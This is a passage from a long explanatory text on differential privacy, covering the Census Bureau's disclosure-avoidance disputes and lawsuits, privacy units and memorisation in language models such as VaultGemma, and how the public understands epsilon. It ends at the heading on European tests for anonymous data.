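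The first two rows of the table support the signatories. The voter's own record changes the estimate by 0.3 points, and the neighbours and the surname account for the rest. In a very small block, the voter's own record can matter much more. If the voter is the only Black resident of a block of four, exact counts give an estimate of 40%, and counts without the voter's record give zero. Noise of two or three people hides that difference. Such cases barely affect an average over 5.8 million voters, so the test by Kenny and colleagues could not have shown the main benefit of the new system.

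The signatories' standard also weakens the Bureau's original case. If predicting race from a neighbourhood's make-up is not a breach, the Bureau should not count correct matches that could have been predicted from the neighbourhood alone. Many of the 52 million confirmed matches may be of this kind. Ruggles and Van Riper were in effect asking the Bureau to subtract them, and the later figure of 3.4 million is much closer to a count without them.

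The two sides also disagree about what the public thinks the Bureau has promised. Someone who leaves the race question blank because they don't want strangers to know their race gets little protection from either system if they live among people of the same race. The letter's signatories can truthfully say that the Bureau did not disclose the answer, but Kenny and colleagues can also truthfully say that a stranger can still guess it.

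### Whether the guarantee measures the wrong risk

Some economists and statisticians accept the mathematics of differential privacy but object that it limits the wrong quantity. Hotz, Bollinger and colleagues (2022) argue in *Balancing data privacy and usability in the federal statistical system* that agencies should measure the absolute risk that someone will learn a respondent's information, since this is what respondents should care about. An agency could then weigh that risk against what the public gains from the data.

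Two hypothetical releases show why the choice matters. One raises the chance that an attacker identifies a person's answer from one in a million to one in ten thousand. The other raises it from 60% to 80%. A limit of ε = 1 rules out the first release because it multiplies the odds by about 100, even though the person's risk remains tiny. The same limit allows the second, which multiplies the odds by only about 2.7 but turns a weak guess into a fairly confident one. An agency that looked only at ε might withhold a useful table about a small group to prevent a negligible increase in risk.

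In 2019, Ruggles and three colleagues made a legal version of the objection. They argued that differential privacy goes far beyond what census law and precedent require, because the law protects respondents' identities and the Bureau had published useful data safely for decades.

Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues (2023), most of them at the Bureau, replied in *An in-depth examination of requirements for disclosure risk assessment*. They listed properties a good measure of risk should have and compared three candidates: absolute risk, how much a release changes an attacker's beliefs, and how much those beliefs differ depending on whether a person's record is included. None had all the properties, but the last had the most and absolute risk had the fewest.

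One difficulty with absolute risk is that it depends on what the attacker already knows. Kifer and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the reply, use the example of a table that shows 523 women aged 52, including Jessie. Someone who knows the ages of the other 522 can work out Jessie's age from the table, while someone who knows nothing about them learns almost nothing about it. To state the absolute risk, the Bureau would have to decide which attackers to worry about, and Kifer and colleagues expect economists and statisticians to disagree about that.

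Another difficulty is that absolute risk includes what the neighbours' answers reveal. The Bureau could lower that part of the risk only by hiding the make-up of the block, which is what mapmakers and researchers want to know. Kifer and colleagues therefore count an unwanted inference as a breach only if including the person's own information caused it. This definition settles what counts as a breach for an agency with a duty of confidentiality. It does not address Hotz and colleagues' point about weighing the benefits of protection against the loss of accuracy, because even a risk that comes entirely from a person's own record can be too small to justify that loss.

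Kifer and colleagues also defend treating every inference as potentially sensitive, without ranking inferences by harm. This approach fits the laws that govern the Bureau, and it lets people change their minds later about which facts could hurt them. That flexibility has become more important since 2022, because the government now proposes to ask about citizenship.

A different criticism is that the Bureau's ε is too large to give meaningful protection. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez (2025), in *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models*, write that small values of ε make data useless and large ones make the guarantee meaningless. An agency that chooses a large ε has to test the published data for leaks, as it did with older methods, even though the promise of protection by design was the main reason to change methods. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez also say that hiding whether someone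 took part is irrelevant in a national census, but the replace-one convention already addresses that objection.

The objection about ε is harder to answer. Kulynych and colleagues' more precise analysis of the state-level tables still put the worst-case gain at 52 percentage points, and nobody would choose so high a limit if a lower one left the tables just as accurate. But that limit assumes an attacker who knows every other record, and the practical danger is probably much smaller. The Bureau is therefore relying on a judgement about realistic attackers, which is close to what Hotz and colleagues recommend.

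Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez prefer a version of k-anonymity in which the chance of linking any record to the right person is at most 1 in k. With k = 5 that is 20%, which is easier to explain than an ε. But they acknowledge that k-anonymity alone does not stop an attacker from learning a sensitive fact that everyone in a group shares. A common remedy, which requires varied answers within each group, can backfire. If 1% of people have a disease and a group is half positive and half negative, each member's apparent risk rises from 1% to 50%.

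### Lawsuits over the method

Alabama sued in March 2021 to stop the Census Bureau from using differential privacy in the redistricting data, and 16 other states supported the lawsuit. According to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *“Data Privacy” Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026), a court refused the state's request in June and Alabama dropped the case. The Bureau published the data in August, and states used them to draw their districts.

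America First Legal, a group co-founded by President Trump's adviser Stephen Miller, brought a second case in September 2025. The plaintiffs, who include the College Republicans of the University of South Florida and the Florida congressman Byron Donalds, asked for new 2020 results. They argued that differential privacy had distorted the population totals and moved seats in Congress away from Republican states. The state totals contained no noise, so the method cannot have moved any seats. According to Democracy Docket, the plaintiffs also wanted to stop the Bureau from using the same statistical methods in 2030.

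A three-judge court dismissed the case in February 2026 because the plaintiffs had sued too late, and dismissed a revised version in July. The plaintiffs appealed to the Supreme Court, which docketed the case in August. The Department of Justice's *Motion of the Federal Appellees to Affirm*, filed in October, requested that the justices uphold the dismissal. The motion describes the dispute as one about imputation, which here means filling in data for households that the census failed to reach. The questions it presents are whether the plaintiffs have the right to sue and whether they sued in time, so even a full hearing might not resolve any question about differential privacy. The case was still pending in the autumn of 2026.

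### The ban on noise and the 2030 census

By then the government had abandoned the method it was defending. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order that took effect on June 4, bans the Bureau from using "noise infusion" in any statistical product. The Bureau must instead coarsen its statistics, for example by rounding or using wider age groups, and may withhold figures only as a last resort. The department said noise had undermined public confidence in its data.

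The ban covers more than differential privacy. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) also counts record swapping and synthetic data as noise, so the Bureau cannot return to the swapping it used in 2010. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez's version of k-anonymity would lose one of its main tools, shuffling values among similar records. The order does not affect tables the Bureau has already published, including those from 2020.

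Jarosz, Lee and Dick (2026) report in *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* that George Cook, the Bureau's acting director, told a statistics conference in August that the Bureau still reads Title 13 as forbidding publications that let someone identify people by reconstructing the records. Under that reading, the Bureau still has the problem that led it to adopt differential privacy, but fewer ways to solve it. Dinur and Nissim's attack works whatever the source of the errors in the answers, so rounding prevents it only if the rounding is severe or the Bureau publishes far fewer counts. Damien Desfontaines, who signed the 2021 letter, similarly argues in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that the field cannot escape this trade-off by giving up a tool.

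Small places and small groups are likely to lose the most. The last redistricting file without noise, from 1980, had less detail on race, no voting-age population and block counts for only some areas. In *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (NPR, 2026), Abowd said the 2030 redistricting data would need a complete redesign and most political mapmakers would probably find the result unusable. The ban has also delayed the American Community Survey, a large yearly sample that supplies most of the country's local data on income, housing and health insurance. The Bureau has indefinitely postponed the survey's one-year figures for 2025.

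The Bureau plans to publish a trial product for 2030 in mid-2027. Jarosz and colleagues report that it will use a simulated version of the confidential records, so outside researchers can compare the protected tables with the unprotected originals. This would allow the test that Ruggles and Van Riper wanted in 2022, which compares an attack on the tables with guesses from population patterns. The method could change again before then, because the ban is a departmental order that a new administration could revoke. Republicans in Congress have also introduced legislation, but the Georgetown Center says it concerns a citizenship question.

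That question makes the choice of method matter more. The Georgetown Center quotes the Center for Renewing America, which White House budget director Russell Vought founded, as complaining that differential privacy makes it impossible "to ascertain the status of individuals" even if the census asks about citizenship. The Georgetown Center infers that one aim of the ban is to help identify noncitizens. Exact counts for small blocks could do this, just as the tables for the three-person block revealed its residents' race. Noise would hide a single noncitizen in a block but not a neighbourhood where most residents are noncitizens, so an official could find such neighbourhoods with exact or noisy tables.

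The administration has also proposed dropping the questions on race, ethnicity and sexual orientation from the 2030 census, and leaving noncitizens without green cards out of the count, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Floats Barring Many Noncitizens From Census*. Jarosz and colleagues report that leaked planning documents list the ban on noise as a reason for dropping the questions. Dropping them would remove the block-level figures that Kenny and colleagues used to predict race, but also the figures that show whether a district map dilutes the votes of a minority. The White House budget office was still reviewing the changes in October 2026, Hardy (2026) reports in *Counted*, and public comments closed on the 13th of that month.

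## Language models and the question of whose data is protected

Each census form covers one household, so the Census Bureau could say exactly what it means to add or remove a person's answers. A language model's training data has no equally clear unit. Developers train the model to predict the next word in trillions of words of web pages, emails, books and code, and one page may discuss dozens of people who did not write it. Before anyone can call the model differentially private, they have to choose what counts as one contribution.

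### The same ε with different units

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers usually cut the training text into sequences of a fixed number of tokens, and a sequence rarely corresponds to one document, let alone to one person's data. The table shows what a small ε hides under each common privacy unit.

| Privacy unit | What a small ε hides | What it may leave exposed |
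|---|---|---|
| One word | Whether a given word was in the text | What the rest of the sentence gives away |
| One sequence | A fact stated in a single stretch of text | A fact repeated later in the same document |
| One document | A fact stated in a single document | A fact that several documents mention |
| One user | Everything one account wrote | What other people wrote about that user |

Two models with ε = 1 can therefore have very different privacy guarantees. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to making private synthetic data, notes that most papers on synthetic text do not discuss the unit of privacy, which suggests that they protect one training example at a time.

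The word is the weakest unit of protection. Some methods disguise a text by randomly replacing each word with a similar one, and each replacement has its own ε. These values add up under composition, so a 100-word message with ε = 1 per word has a total ε of up to 100. For this reason, *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction* (2025) gives every document the same total ε, a precaution it says earlier work missed.

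Protecting a whole user takes more effort than protecting a single document. The developer can keep only one document from each person, or keep several and account for all of them. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) compares two ways of keeping several. One applies the group privacy rule to each person's documents. The other changes DP-SGD to sample users instead of documents and limits what each user contributes to a training step. Both require the developer to know who wrote what, which is realistic for a messaging app but not for text copied from the web.

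### A phone number in fifty documents

Suppose Maria's phone number appears in fifty documents and each document is one privacy unit. To train a model without the number, the developer would have to remove all fifty documents, and the limit for a group of fifty is 50ε. At ε = 0.1, the largest factor by which an output's probability can change rises from 1.105 to 148. At ε = 2, it rises from 7.4 to about 10^43, which is too large to be a useful limit.

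User-level differential privacy solves the problem if Maria posted the number fifty times from one account, because the limit for all her posts together is ε. If fifty other people posted it, the limit is still 50ε, and withholding everything Maria ever wrote would make no difference.

50ε is an upper limit, and the model may reveal far less. But repetition makes ordinary models more likely to reproduce text. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reviews a study in which a model trained on unfiltered data produced ten times as many memorised tokens as one trained on data with duplicates removed. Another study found that memorisation rises more than proportionally with the number of copies. Removing duplicates would do little to protect Maria, however, because the fifty pages that contain her phone number are not copies of one another.

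Differential privacy in effect treats a fact as general knowledge if it is repeated often. This works well for the capital of France, which appears in many documents and which people want a model to get right, but badly for a number that a harasser has posted on fifty forums. The training procedure does not distinguish between the two cases because it does not depend on what a text means.

### Text without a clear owner

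In *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022) argue that no choice of unit fully solves this problem, because people write about one another. In their main example, Alice texts Bob that she is getting a divorce. Bob replies with a question about custody of her children and later tells Charlie the news. Deleting Alice's messages leaves Bob's question, from which a reader can guess that she is getting divorced. Deleting the whole conversation still leaves the one between Bob and Charlie, in which Alice took no part.

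The emails of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, contain a real case. To arrange insurance, an employee sent a colleague the social security number of his wife, who did not work at Enron. A differential privacy guarantee for each Enron employee would protect the husband's emails, and would also cover her number as long as nobody else repeated it. But she has no say in whether he contributes his emails.

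The number of people who know a secret is also a poor guide to how sensitive it is. More than 300 journalists worked on the Panama Papers, a leak of documents about shell companies, for a year before publishing. If differential privacy protects each journalist's data with ε = 0.1, the bound for 300 of them together is ε = 30. The guarantee is therefore weakest for secrets shared by large groups, even when those secrets are very sensitive.

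Brown and colleagues draw on Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, in which privacy means that information flows in ways that suit the setting. Whether a flow is acceptable depends on whom the information concerns, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is and on what terms they share it, but the value of ε depends on none of these. For example, someone in a mental health crisis can tell a counsellor things that the counsellor may pass on to emergency services but not to an employer.

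Ideally, they say, the unit would be the secret itself, so that adding or removing every mention of Alice's divorce would barely change the model. A developer would then need to find every mention, including Bob's question about custody, but differential privacy is attractive largely because it avoids such judgements about content. Filters that delete sensitive text before training face the same difficulty, and can miss even a social security number if someone writes it out in words.

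Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the argument has limits. The mathematical guarantee holds no matter how people's texts overlap, and a model trained with it protects privacy better than the same model trained without it. The guarantee also suits data that stay with one person, such as a search history. McSherry and Mittal reached a similar conclusion in their debate over correlated records, but the problem is harder for text because Bob's messages state Alice's secret outright, while friends' records in the location data they discussed offered only clues about the target.

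They propose training models only on text that its writers meant for the public, and adapting them to private data only on the user's own device. They stress that text anyone can find online was not necessarily meant for everyone. But much writing that was meant for the public, such as news reports and memoirs, also describes people who would rather not appear in it. The proposal respects the writers' wishes but leaves open what to do about the people they describe.

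### VaultGemma

Most organisations that use differential privacy with language models apply it only to fine-tuning, a shorter round of further training on their own data. The much larger set of text used for pretraining, the original training, then has no protection. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, which it trained with DP-SGD from the start. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) called it the largest open model trained this way.

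Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in the technical report *VaultGemma*, describe training a language model of that name on the 13 trillion tokens used for Google's earlier Gemma 2 models. It has one billion parameters, which is small for a language model. The noise that DP-SGD adds to the sum of the gradients does not grow with the number of examples in a batch, so a larger batch dilutes it. Google's experiments showed that private training calls for a much smaller model and much larger batches than usual. VaultGemma's batches averaged about 518,000 sequences, and training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 specialised chips, so each sequence was used about four times.

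The privacy unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words, with ε at most 2 and δ at most 1.1 × 10^−10. The developers split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together. They also sampled some documents up to seven times and counted the copies as separate units. For a sequence that occurs seven times, the group rule gives ε = 14 and a δ of about one in 50,000. For thirteen or more sequences, the rule gives a δ above 1 and so sets no limit. Maria's fifty documents are well beyond that point. A more exact analysis might give a somewhat better result for smaller groups.

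Sinha and McKenna write that VaultGemma "essentially does not know" a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but can generally supply a fact that many sequences contain. They add that protecting users rather than sequences would be a better choice wherever a developer can tell whose data is whose.

The loss in accuracy is large. The table compares VaultGemma with an ordinary Google model of the same size and with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

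| Test | VaultGemma (1 billion parameters) | Gemma 3 (1 billion) | GPT-2 (1.5 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science questions (ARC-Easy) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Google compares this performance to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. The gap is widest on trivia, as one would expect if the answers appear in relatively few documents.

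To test for memorisation, the developers took about a million samples of the training text, gave the model 50 tokens from each and checked whether it produced the next 50. They counted exact matches and near matches, in which up to 10% of the text differed. Every earlier Gemma model reproduced some of its training text, but VaultGemma reproduced none that they could detect. This is good evidence that VaultGemma does not recite passages, but it might still give Maria's number in answer to a question, because the test detects only text close to the original wording.

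Google does not appear to have released a successor to VaultGemma. In a June 2026 conference talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha discussed private fine-tuning of Gemma models with the same software. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (November 2026) still uses VaultGemma as its example of a model with private pretraining.

### How much private fine-tuning hides

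In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) tested how well private fine-tuning hides the data used for it. They fine-tuned openly documented models, mainly Pythia 1B, on six datasets. Some of the data, such as emails, computer code and books, resembled the pretraining text, while other data, including German Wikipedia articles, did not.

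They then ran two membership inference attacks. An attack's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen member above a randomly chosen non-member, so guessing scores 0.5. The stronger attack compares the model with another that the attacker fine-tuned in the same way on different records from the same source. The weaker one compares it with a general reference model. The table gives averages over four fine-tuning methods.

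| Attack | Data used for fine-tuning | No privacy | ε = 8 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | Similar to pretraining data | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Stronger | Different from pretraining data | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Weaker | Similar to pretraining data | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Weaker | Different from pretraining data | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Private fine-tuning greatly reduced the success of both attacks. At the same ε, the attacks did better when the new data resembled the pretraining text, and they did almost equally well whether the pretraining text included those exact documents or only similar ones. The fine-tuning method also mattered. On data unlike the pretraining text, at ε = 8, the stronger attack scored 0.64 against LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, and 0.87 against fine-tuning only the model's last layer.

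The stronger attack's scores of 0.61 and 0.64 at ε = 0.1 need a different explanation. They exceed 0.525, the limit on guessing who took part that was explained earlier, which also applies to this score. One record's influence on a correctly trained model therefore can't account for them. The attacker's own comparison model might supply some of the signal, or the software might add too little noise, as Wang and colleagues found in other systems. The privacy unit could also be responsible, because the guarantee covers only a single passage. If several passages from one book or email thread go into the training set together, an attacker can use all of them to detect any one.

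### Why private models make more false statements

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* that models that learn little from any single document make more false statements, known as hallucinations. Such models might also be expected to know fewer rare facts.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, with 512 tokens as the privacy unit. These included 124 articles on AI products and related topics, most of which did not exist when GPT-J was first trained. The researchers asked the model to write an article for each title, and another program checked what share of its claims the real article supported. After ordinary fine-tuning, 37.7% of the claims about AI were supported. The share was 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8, compared with 32.9% without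 fine-tuning. These differences are small, and the one at ε = 16 was not statistically significant when the researchers averaged the results by topic. Human judges found a clearer gap among the better articles, where they judged that the source supported 54% of the ordinary model's claims and 32% of the private model's.

Private pretraining had a larger effect. On the AI articles, VaultGemma got 43.2% of its claims right and Gemma 3 got 51.9%. On 231 science articles written after 2020, VaultGemma scored 39.5% and Gemma 3 scored 50.4%. VaultGemma's training data very probably included those articles, but the model scored about the same as GPT-2 (39.1%), which was trained before they were written.

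Ramesh and colleagues attribute the errors to the noise added in private training. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the noise spreads these probabilities over more tokens, so wrong continuations become more likely. The researchers reproduced the effect in a tiny model that only counted which word followed which in invented statements of the form "person, food, place". The more noise they added to the counts, the more false statements the model produced.

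They also measured how often a fact has to appear before a private model learns it. They invented capitals for fictional countries and trained GPT-2 on these facts for 15 passes through the data. Without private training, one appearance per pass was enough. At ε = 30, the model needed 60 appearances per pass, and at ε = 13 or below it learned nothing even from 60. For a group of 60 copies at ε = 13, the guarantee sets a limit of ε = 780, which allows practically anything. The model's failure to learn the facts shows how loose the group limit can be in a small training run. Someone in Maria's position might be much safer than the 50ε limit guarantees. But VaultGemma, with its far larger batches, did learn facts that recur often, so this result may not carry over to large models.

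In a hospital's records, a patient's address and a rare reaction to a drug both appear only a few times. A small ε hides both, so a doctor who asks about the reaction may get a fluent but false answer, which could do more harm than no answer.

### Guessing facts about a writer

A model can also reveal things about people whose data it never trained on. In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich gave language models comments from 520 users of the discussion website Reddit and asked them to guess details such as age, sex, location, occupation and income. The first guess of GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, matched the human annotators' answer up to 85% of the time, and one of its top three guesses matched about 95% of the time. It cost about a hundredth as much as human labour. One comment mentioned waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", an unusual manoeuvre that drivers make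 in Melbourne, and from this the model named Melbourne as the location.

Research since GPT-4 has moved from guessing people's characteristics to identifying them. In February 2026, Simon Lermen, Daniel Paleka and colleagues used language models to link anonymous accounts to profiles elsewhere. The models listed identifying details in each person's writing, searched for similar profiles and then compared the best candidates. In the most successful test, the method found 68% of the true matches, and 90% of the matches it claimed were correct. The best method without language models found almost none of the true matches. People who write under a pseudonym have long relied on how much work it takes to unmask them, and these results show that language models can greatly reduce that work.

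The guarantee of DP-SGD does not address such inferences because it compares models trained with and without a person's data, given the same input. Suppose that a model trained on nothing the writer wrote has an 80% chance of answering "Melbourne" after reading the comment. At ε = 0.1, with one user as the unit, adding all the writer's posts to the training data can move that chance only to between 78% and 82%. The guarantee holds, but the model will probably still name the city. The link between hook turns and Melbourne comes from many other people's writing, and differential privacy allows a model to learn it. The clue comes from the comment, which is not training data.

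Protecting the comment requires changing its text. The writer could leave out the clue, but would first have to recognise it as one. Software could replace words at random before the text reaches the model, but as described earlier, enough noise to hide a city tends to destroy the meaning as well. *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction* also examines how language models can use context to restore text disguised in this way.

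The text people give a chatbot can leak in other ways. Thornton, Pritom and Gupta (2026), in *PANOPTICON*, study attacks on models that run across several computers, where one participant tries to rebuild a user's prompt from the intermediate numbers it handles. Private training does not protect prompts from these attacks either. Since publishing real prompts would be unethical, the researchers published 67,718 invented ones containing the details of 9,674 invented people.

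### Whether protecting training data still matters

Protecting the training data may seem beside the point if a stranger can learn someone's city, age and income from a few comments. Reading the comments is easier than extracting them from a model, and it also works on people whose writing was never in the training data. Advertising a model as private may encourage users to type in more than they should. Thornton and colleagues cite an estimate that 48.4% of research on privacy in language models concerns memorisation, and they think the field has neglected what happens to text when the models are used. Private training also makes models less accurate and leads them to produce more false statements.

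Training data needs protection because it can contain facts that nobody could guess. A model can infer a city from a turn of phrase, but it can't infer a phone number or a particular patient's diagnosis unless the information is in its training data or prompt. In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) attached a made-up identifier to each of a set of real medical cases, fine-tuned models to diagnose them, and then asked for the diagnosis from the identifier alone. A model could answer correctly only if it had memorised which patient had which illness. They found that memorisation grew with longer training and smaller datasets. Stopping the training early, a common precaution, removed much of it but helped least with rare and unpredictable details, which are often the sensitive ones.

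Attackers have already recovered such details from models trained without differential privacy. Brown and colleagues describe an attack on GPT-2 that extracted a person's full name, address and phone number. A company can correct a web page or delete a chat log, but it cannot recall a model whose parameters thousands of people have downloaded.

Memorisation can also be limited without differential privacy. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained two models on separate halves of the data and penalised the first whenever it gave a token a much higher probability than the second did. This brought memorisation close to the level of an untrained model and kept most of the benefit of fine-tuning, whereas differential privacy lost most of it. Their method has withstood the attacks they tried, but unlike differential privacy, it comes with no proof that it will withstand others. That proof is the main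 reason to accept the smaller benefit from fine-tuning with differential privacy.

The value of private training therefore depends on where the data comes from. People can also find much of what a model might reveal from public web pages by searching, though a page's author may since have deleted it. With hospital notes or job applications, an outsider may have no way to get the information except through the model, and the individual patient or applicant is a natural unit to protect. Private fine-tuning is most useful for such records, provided that someone checks the model's factual claims.

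A chatbot can draw conclusions about a user from their prompts, and if the company trains on those conversations, a later model can also repeat them. Differentially private training with one user as the unit and a small ε would make the next model very unlikely to repeat one user's confession to a stranger. It would not stop the current model from drawing conclusions about that user during the conversation. It would also give Alice only limited protection if Bob and several of her other friends each asked the chatbot how to help her through her divorce.

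## What people expect from differential privacy and what the law asks for

People deciding whether to share their data usually see a sentence or two about differential privacy from a company, a government agency or a newspaper, not the definition. Regulators start from words such as "anonymous" and "identifiable", which are not defined in terms of ε.

### Common descriptions

Differential privacy does not provably limit what anyone can infer about an individual, although it is often described that way. The insurer, for example, learned about Mary's risk from the smoking study. People also often claim that a release cannot compromise the privacy of anyone whose data it does not use. This is true only if, as the founders hold, a prediction from strangers' data takes away no privacy.

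A more accurate description for the general public might read:

Differential privacy limits how much more anyone can learn about you from a result if your data was included. The limit depends on a number called ε and is strict only if ε is small. People can still use the result to draw conclusions about you from patterns in other people's data, whether or not you took part.

Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles (2021), in *I need a better description*, collected 76 real descriptions of differential privacy: 36 from industry, 30 from the media and 10 from academic work. They found six main themes and used a typical description for each. One praises the method as the gold standard, one mentions statistical noise, one promises useful analysis without loss of privacy, and one names Apple and Uber as users. A fifth promises that people who join a dataset run almost no risk. The sixth, a technical description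 from the academic literature, is the only one to acknowledge that information about a whole population can be revealing, but it also claims that joining carries no risk at all. None of the six mentions ε.

### Who can see the data

The descriptions also leave out where the noise is added. In the central model, an organisation collects exact data and adds noise to what it publishes, as the Census Bureau did. In the local model, each person's device adds noise before sending anything, much as Warner's respondents did with their pointers. A hacker who breaks into the organisation's database gets the real records in the central model but only noisy answers in the local model.

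Cummings and colleagues asked 1,216 Americans to imagine sharing either their salary with a pay transparency campaign or their medical records with a research charity. They chose which possible disclosures they would first want to understand better. The table also shows whether a typical system of each kind prevents the disclosure.

| Who might learn a person's details | Respondents who wanted to know more | Central model | Local model |
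|---|---|---|---|
| Other organisations that receive the data | 60.3% | No protection | Protection |
| The organisation collecting the data | 55.3% | No protection | Protection |
| Hackers | 52.1% | No protection | Protection |
| A data analyst at the organisation | 43.5% | No protection | Protection |
| Readers of published graphs | 40.8% | Protection | Protection |
| Police with a court order | 39.8% | No protection | Protection |

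The central model thus protects only against a disclosure that relatively few people worried about. Among those who cared about hacking, the odds of agreeing to share were about three times as high when the researchers said there was no risk of it as when they said the risk was high. The stated risk of disclosure through published graphs made no significant difference.

In a second survey, 1,208 people read one of the six descriptions or none. The descriptions raised people's expectations, sometimes incorrectly. People who read that joining carries almost no risk had 2.6 times the odds of believing that hackers could not get the data. That belief is false under the central model. About half of people's expectations were right for the central model and fewer than half for the local one. No description made people significantly more willing to share.

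The first survey's list of worries did not include predictions from other people's data, and fewer than 2% of respondents added a worry of their own. This gives some support to McSherry's doubt that people normally mean protection against inference when they talk about privacy. The support is weak, because the scenarios were about handing over records and nobody had told the respondents what a model might predict.

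In *Models Matter*, Smart, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2024) tried to correct these expectations with a label like the nutrition table on a food packet. It lists five groups, such as hackers and readers of graphs, and shows whether each could see a person's information with and without the protection. They developed it through interviews with 24 people and then tested several explanations on 698 others. Out of five questions, people who saw the label answered about one more correctly than people who read an earlier text explanation. Neither a metaphor about disguising data nor a short account of how the noise works made a significant difference by itself. Smart and colleagues acknowledge that the label contains the answers to the questions, but they argue that these are the facts people need.

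How well people thought they understood the protection was almost unrelated to how well they actually understood it. Many interviewees compared it to encryption or a firewall, which suggests that information is either locked away or not. One participant correctly objected that data used in a public report is "not completely locked".

The label has a similar weakness. When ε is small, it is reasonable to tell people that readers of a graph will not see their record, but some may conclude that readers can learn nothing about them. Smart and colleagues note that differential privacy does not necessarily protect against inference, but the label has no row for inference. A sixth row could cover people who use the results to make predictions, and both of its columns would have to read "might learn something about you".

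### Explaining ε

The label treats protection as all or nothing. *What Are the Chances?* (Nanayakkara, Smart and colleagues, 2023) tested ways of explaining how strong the protection is. The researchers asked 963 Americans to imagine being the last employee in the earlier staff survey example, who wants to answer that their manager does not support them but fears retaliation. The manager again knows that everyone else will answer yes, is undecided about this employee's answer, and receives the number of "no" answers with Laplace noise of scale 1/ε added.

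The true number is 0 if the employee stays out and 1 if they take part, so the manager's best rule is to suspect the employee whenever the reported number is above 0.5. If the employee stays out, noise pushes the number above 0.5 with probability ½ × e^(−ε/2). If they take part, the probability of a number above 0.5 is 1 − ½ × e^(−ε/2).

| ε | Reports in 100 that arouse suspicion if the employee stays out | If the employee takes part |
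|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48 | 52 |
| 0.5 | 39 | 61 |
| 2 | 18 | 82 |
| 4 | 7 | 93 |

Some respondents read these odds as text, some also saw them as rows of icons, and others saw five sample reports for each choice. One control group read that there was no protection, and another read a description that left out ε. Everyone except the group whose description left out ε answered two true-or-false questions about the risk. Compared with people who saw sample reports, people who saw the odds as text got 0.57 more answers right on average, and those who also saw icons got 0.71 more.

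Compared with the description without ε, the sample reports nearly quadrupled the odds of sharing, while the text and icon versions roughly doubled them. The explanation that people understood least was the most persuasive, so an organisation that judges explanations by how many people agree to share may choose a misleading one. Respondents did react sensibly to ε itself, with the odds of sharing falling by about a fifth for each increase of 1.

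Nanayakkara and colleagues compared taking part in a survey with staying out, because one person can rarely stop a survey from happening. They contrast this with earlier work by Franzen and colleagues, who compared the risk with what it would be if nobody collected any data. The founders of differential privacy disagreed with Dalenius over the same choice of comparison, but here members of the public have to interpret it.

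The manager in this scenario also infers nothing from other people's answers, because the manager already knows them. Suppose instead that the manager knows none of the answers and nine of the other ten employees answer no. At ε = 2, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.7, so the report will be close to 9 or 10. The manager will suspect almost everyone, including an employee who did not take part. The odds in the table would still be correct for the original scenario, but this employee could learn little from them about the danger of retaliation.

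*From Theory to Comprehension* (2024) likewise found that people understood the protection better when researchers translated ε into a specific privacy risk or explained it through randomised response, the technique Warner invented. Professional users of data struggle too. In the study behind *Having Confidence in My Confidence Intervals* (2025), people analysed figures on Wikipedia page views by country, some of them protected with differential privacy. In slides on the findings, Triedman reports that only 3 of 15 participants could work out a confidence interval from several noisy figures, and two of those three had recently taught statistics. One participant found rounding much easier to explain but "statistically fraught".

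### What to ask about a claim

Organisations often publish too little for anyone to judge their guarantee. For *We Need a Standard*, Dibia, Lu and colleagues (2026) interviewed experts about what a label for differential privacy should disclose. The experts agreed that it should include ε, δ and any other measure of privacy loss, such as the ρ that the Census Bureau used. Joseph Near, one of the team, also co-wrote the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) guidance, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (SP 800-226, 2025).

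NIST arranges the things that matter in a pyramid. At the top are ε and the privacy unit, and each level depends on the ones below it. Put as questions, the main points are:

- How large is ε, and does it protect a person, a record or something smaller?
- Whom must people trust with their exact data?
- Does the software really provide the stated guarantee?
- Are the results accurate enough to use, and are they biased against small groups?
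- How does the organisation collect the exact data, secure them and control access to them?

The earlier examples of software that leaked more than its stated ε show why a formula alone is not enough. W3C (2026), the body that develops web standards, has also published a draft guide for reviewers without expertise in differential privacy. It covers trade-offs such as the one between accuracy and the number of parties people must trust.

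NIST describes differential privacy as a measure of the privacy people lose when their data appear in a dataset, so NIST's questions are about protecting the people who contributed data. A hospital could answer all of them well and still publish a warfarin model that helps a stranger guess a patient's genes.

### The European tests for anonymous data

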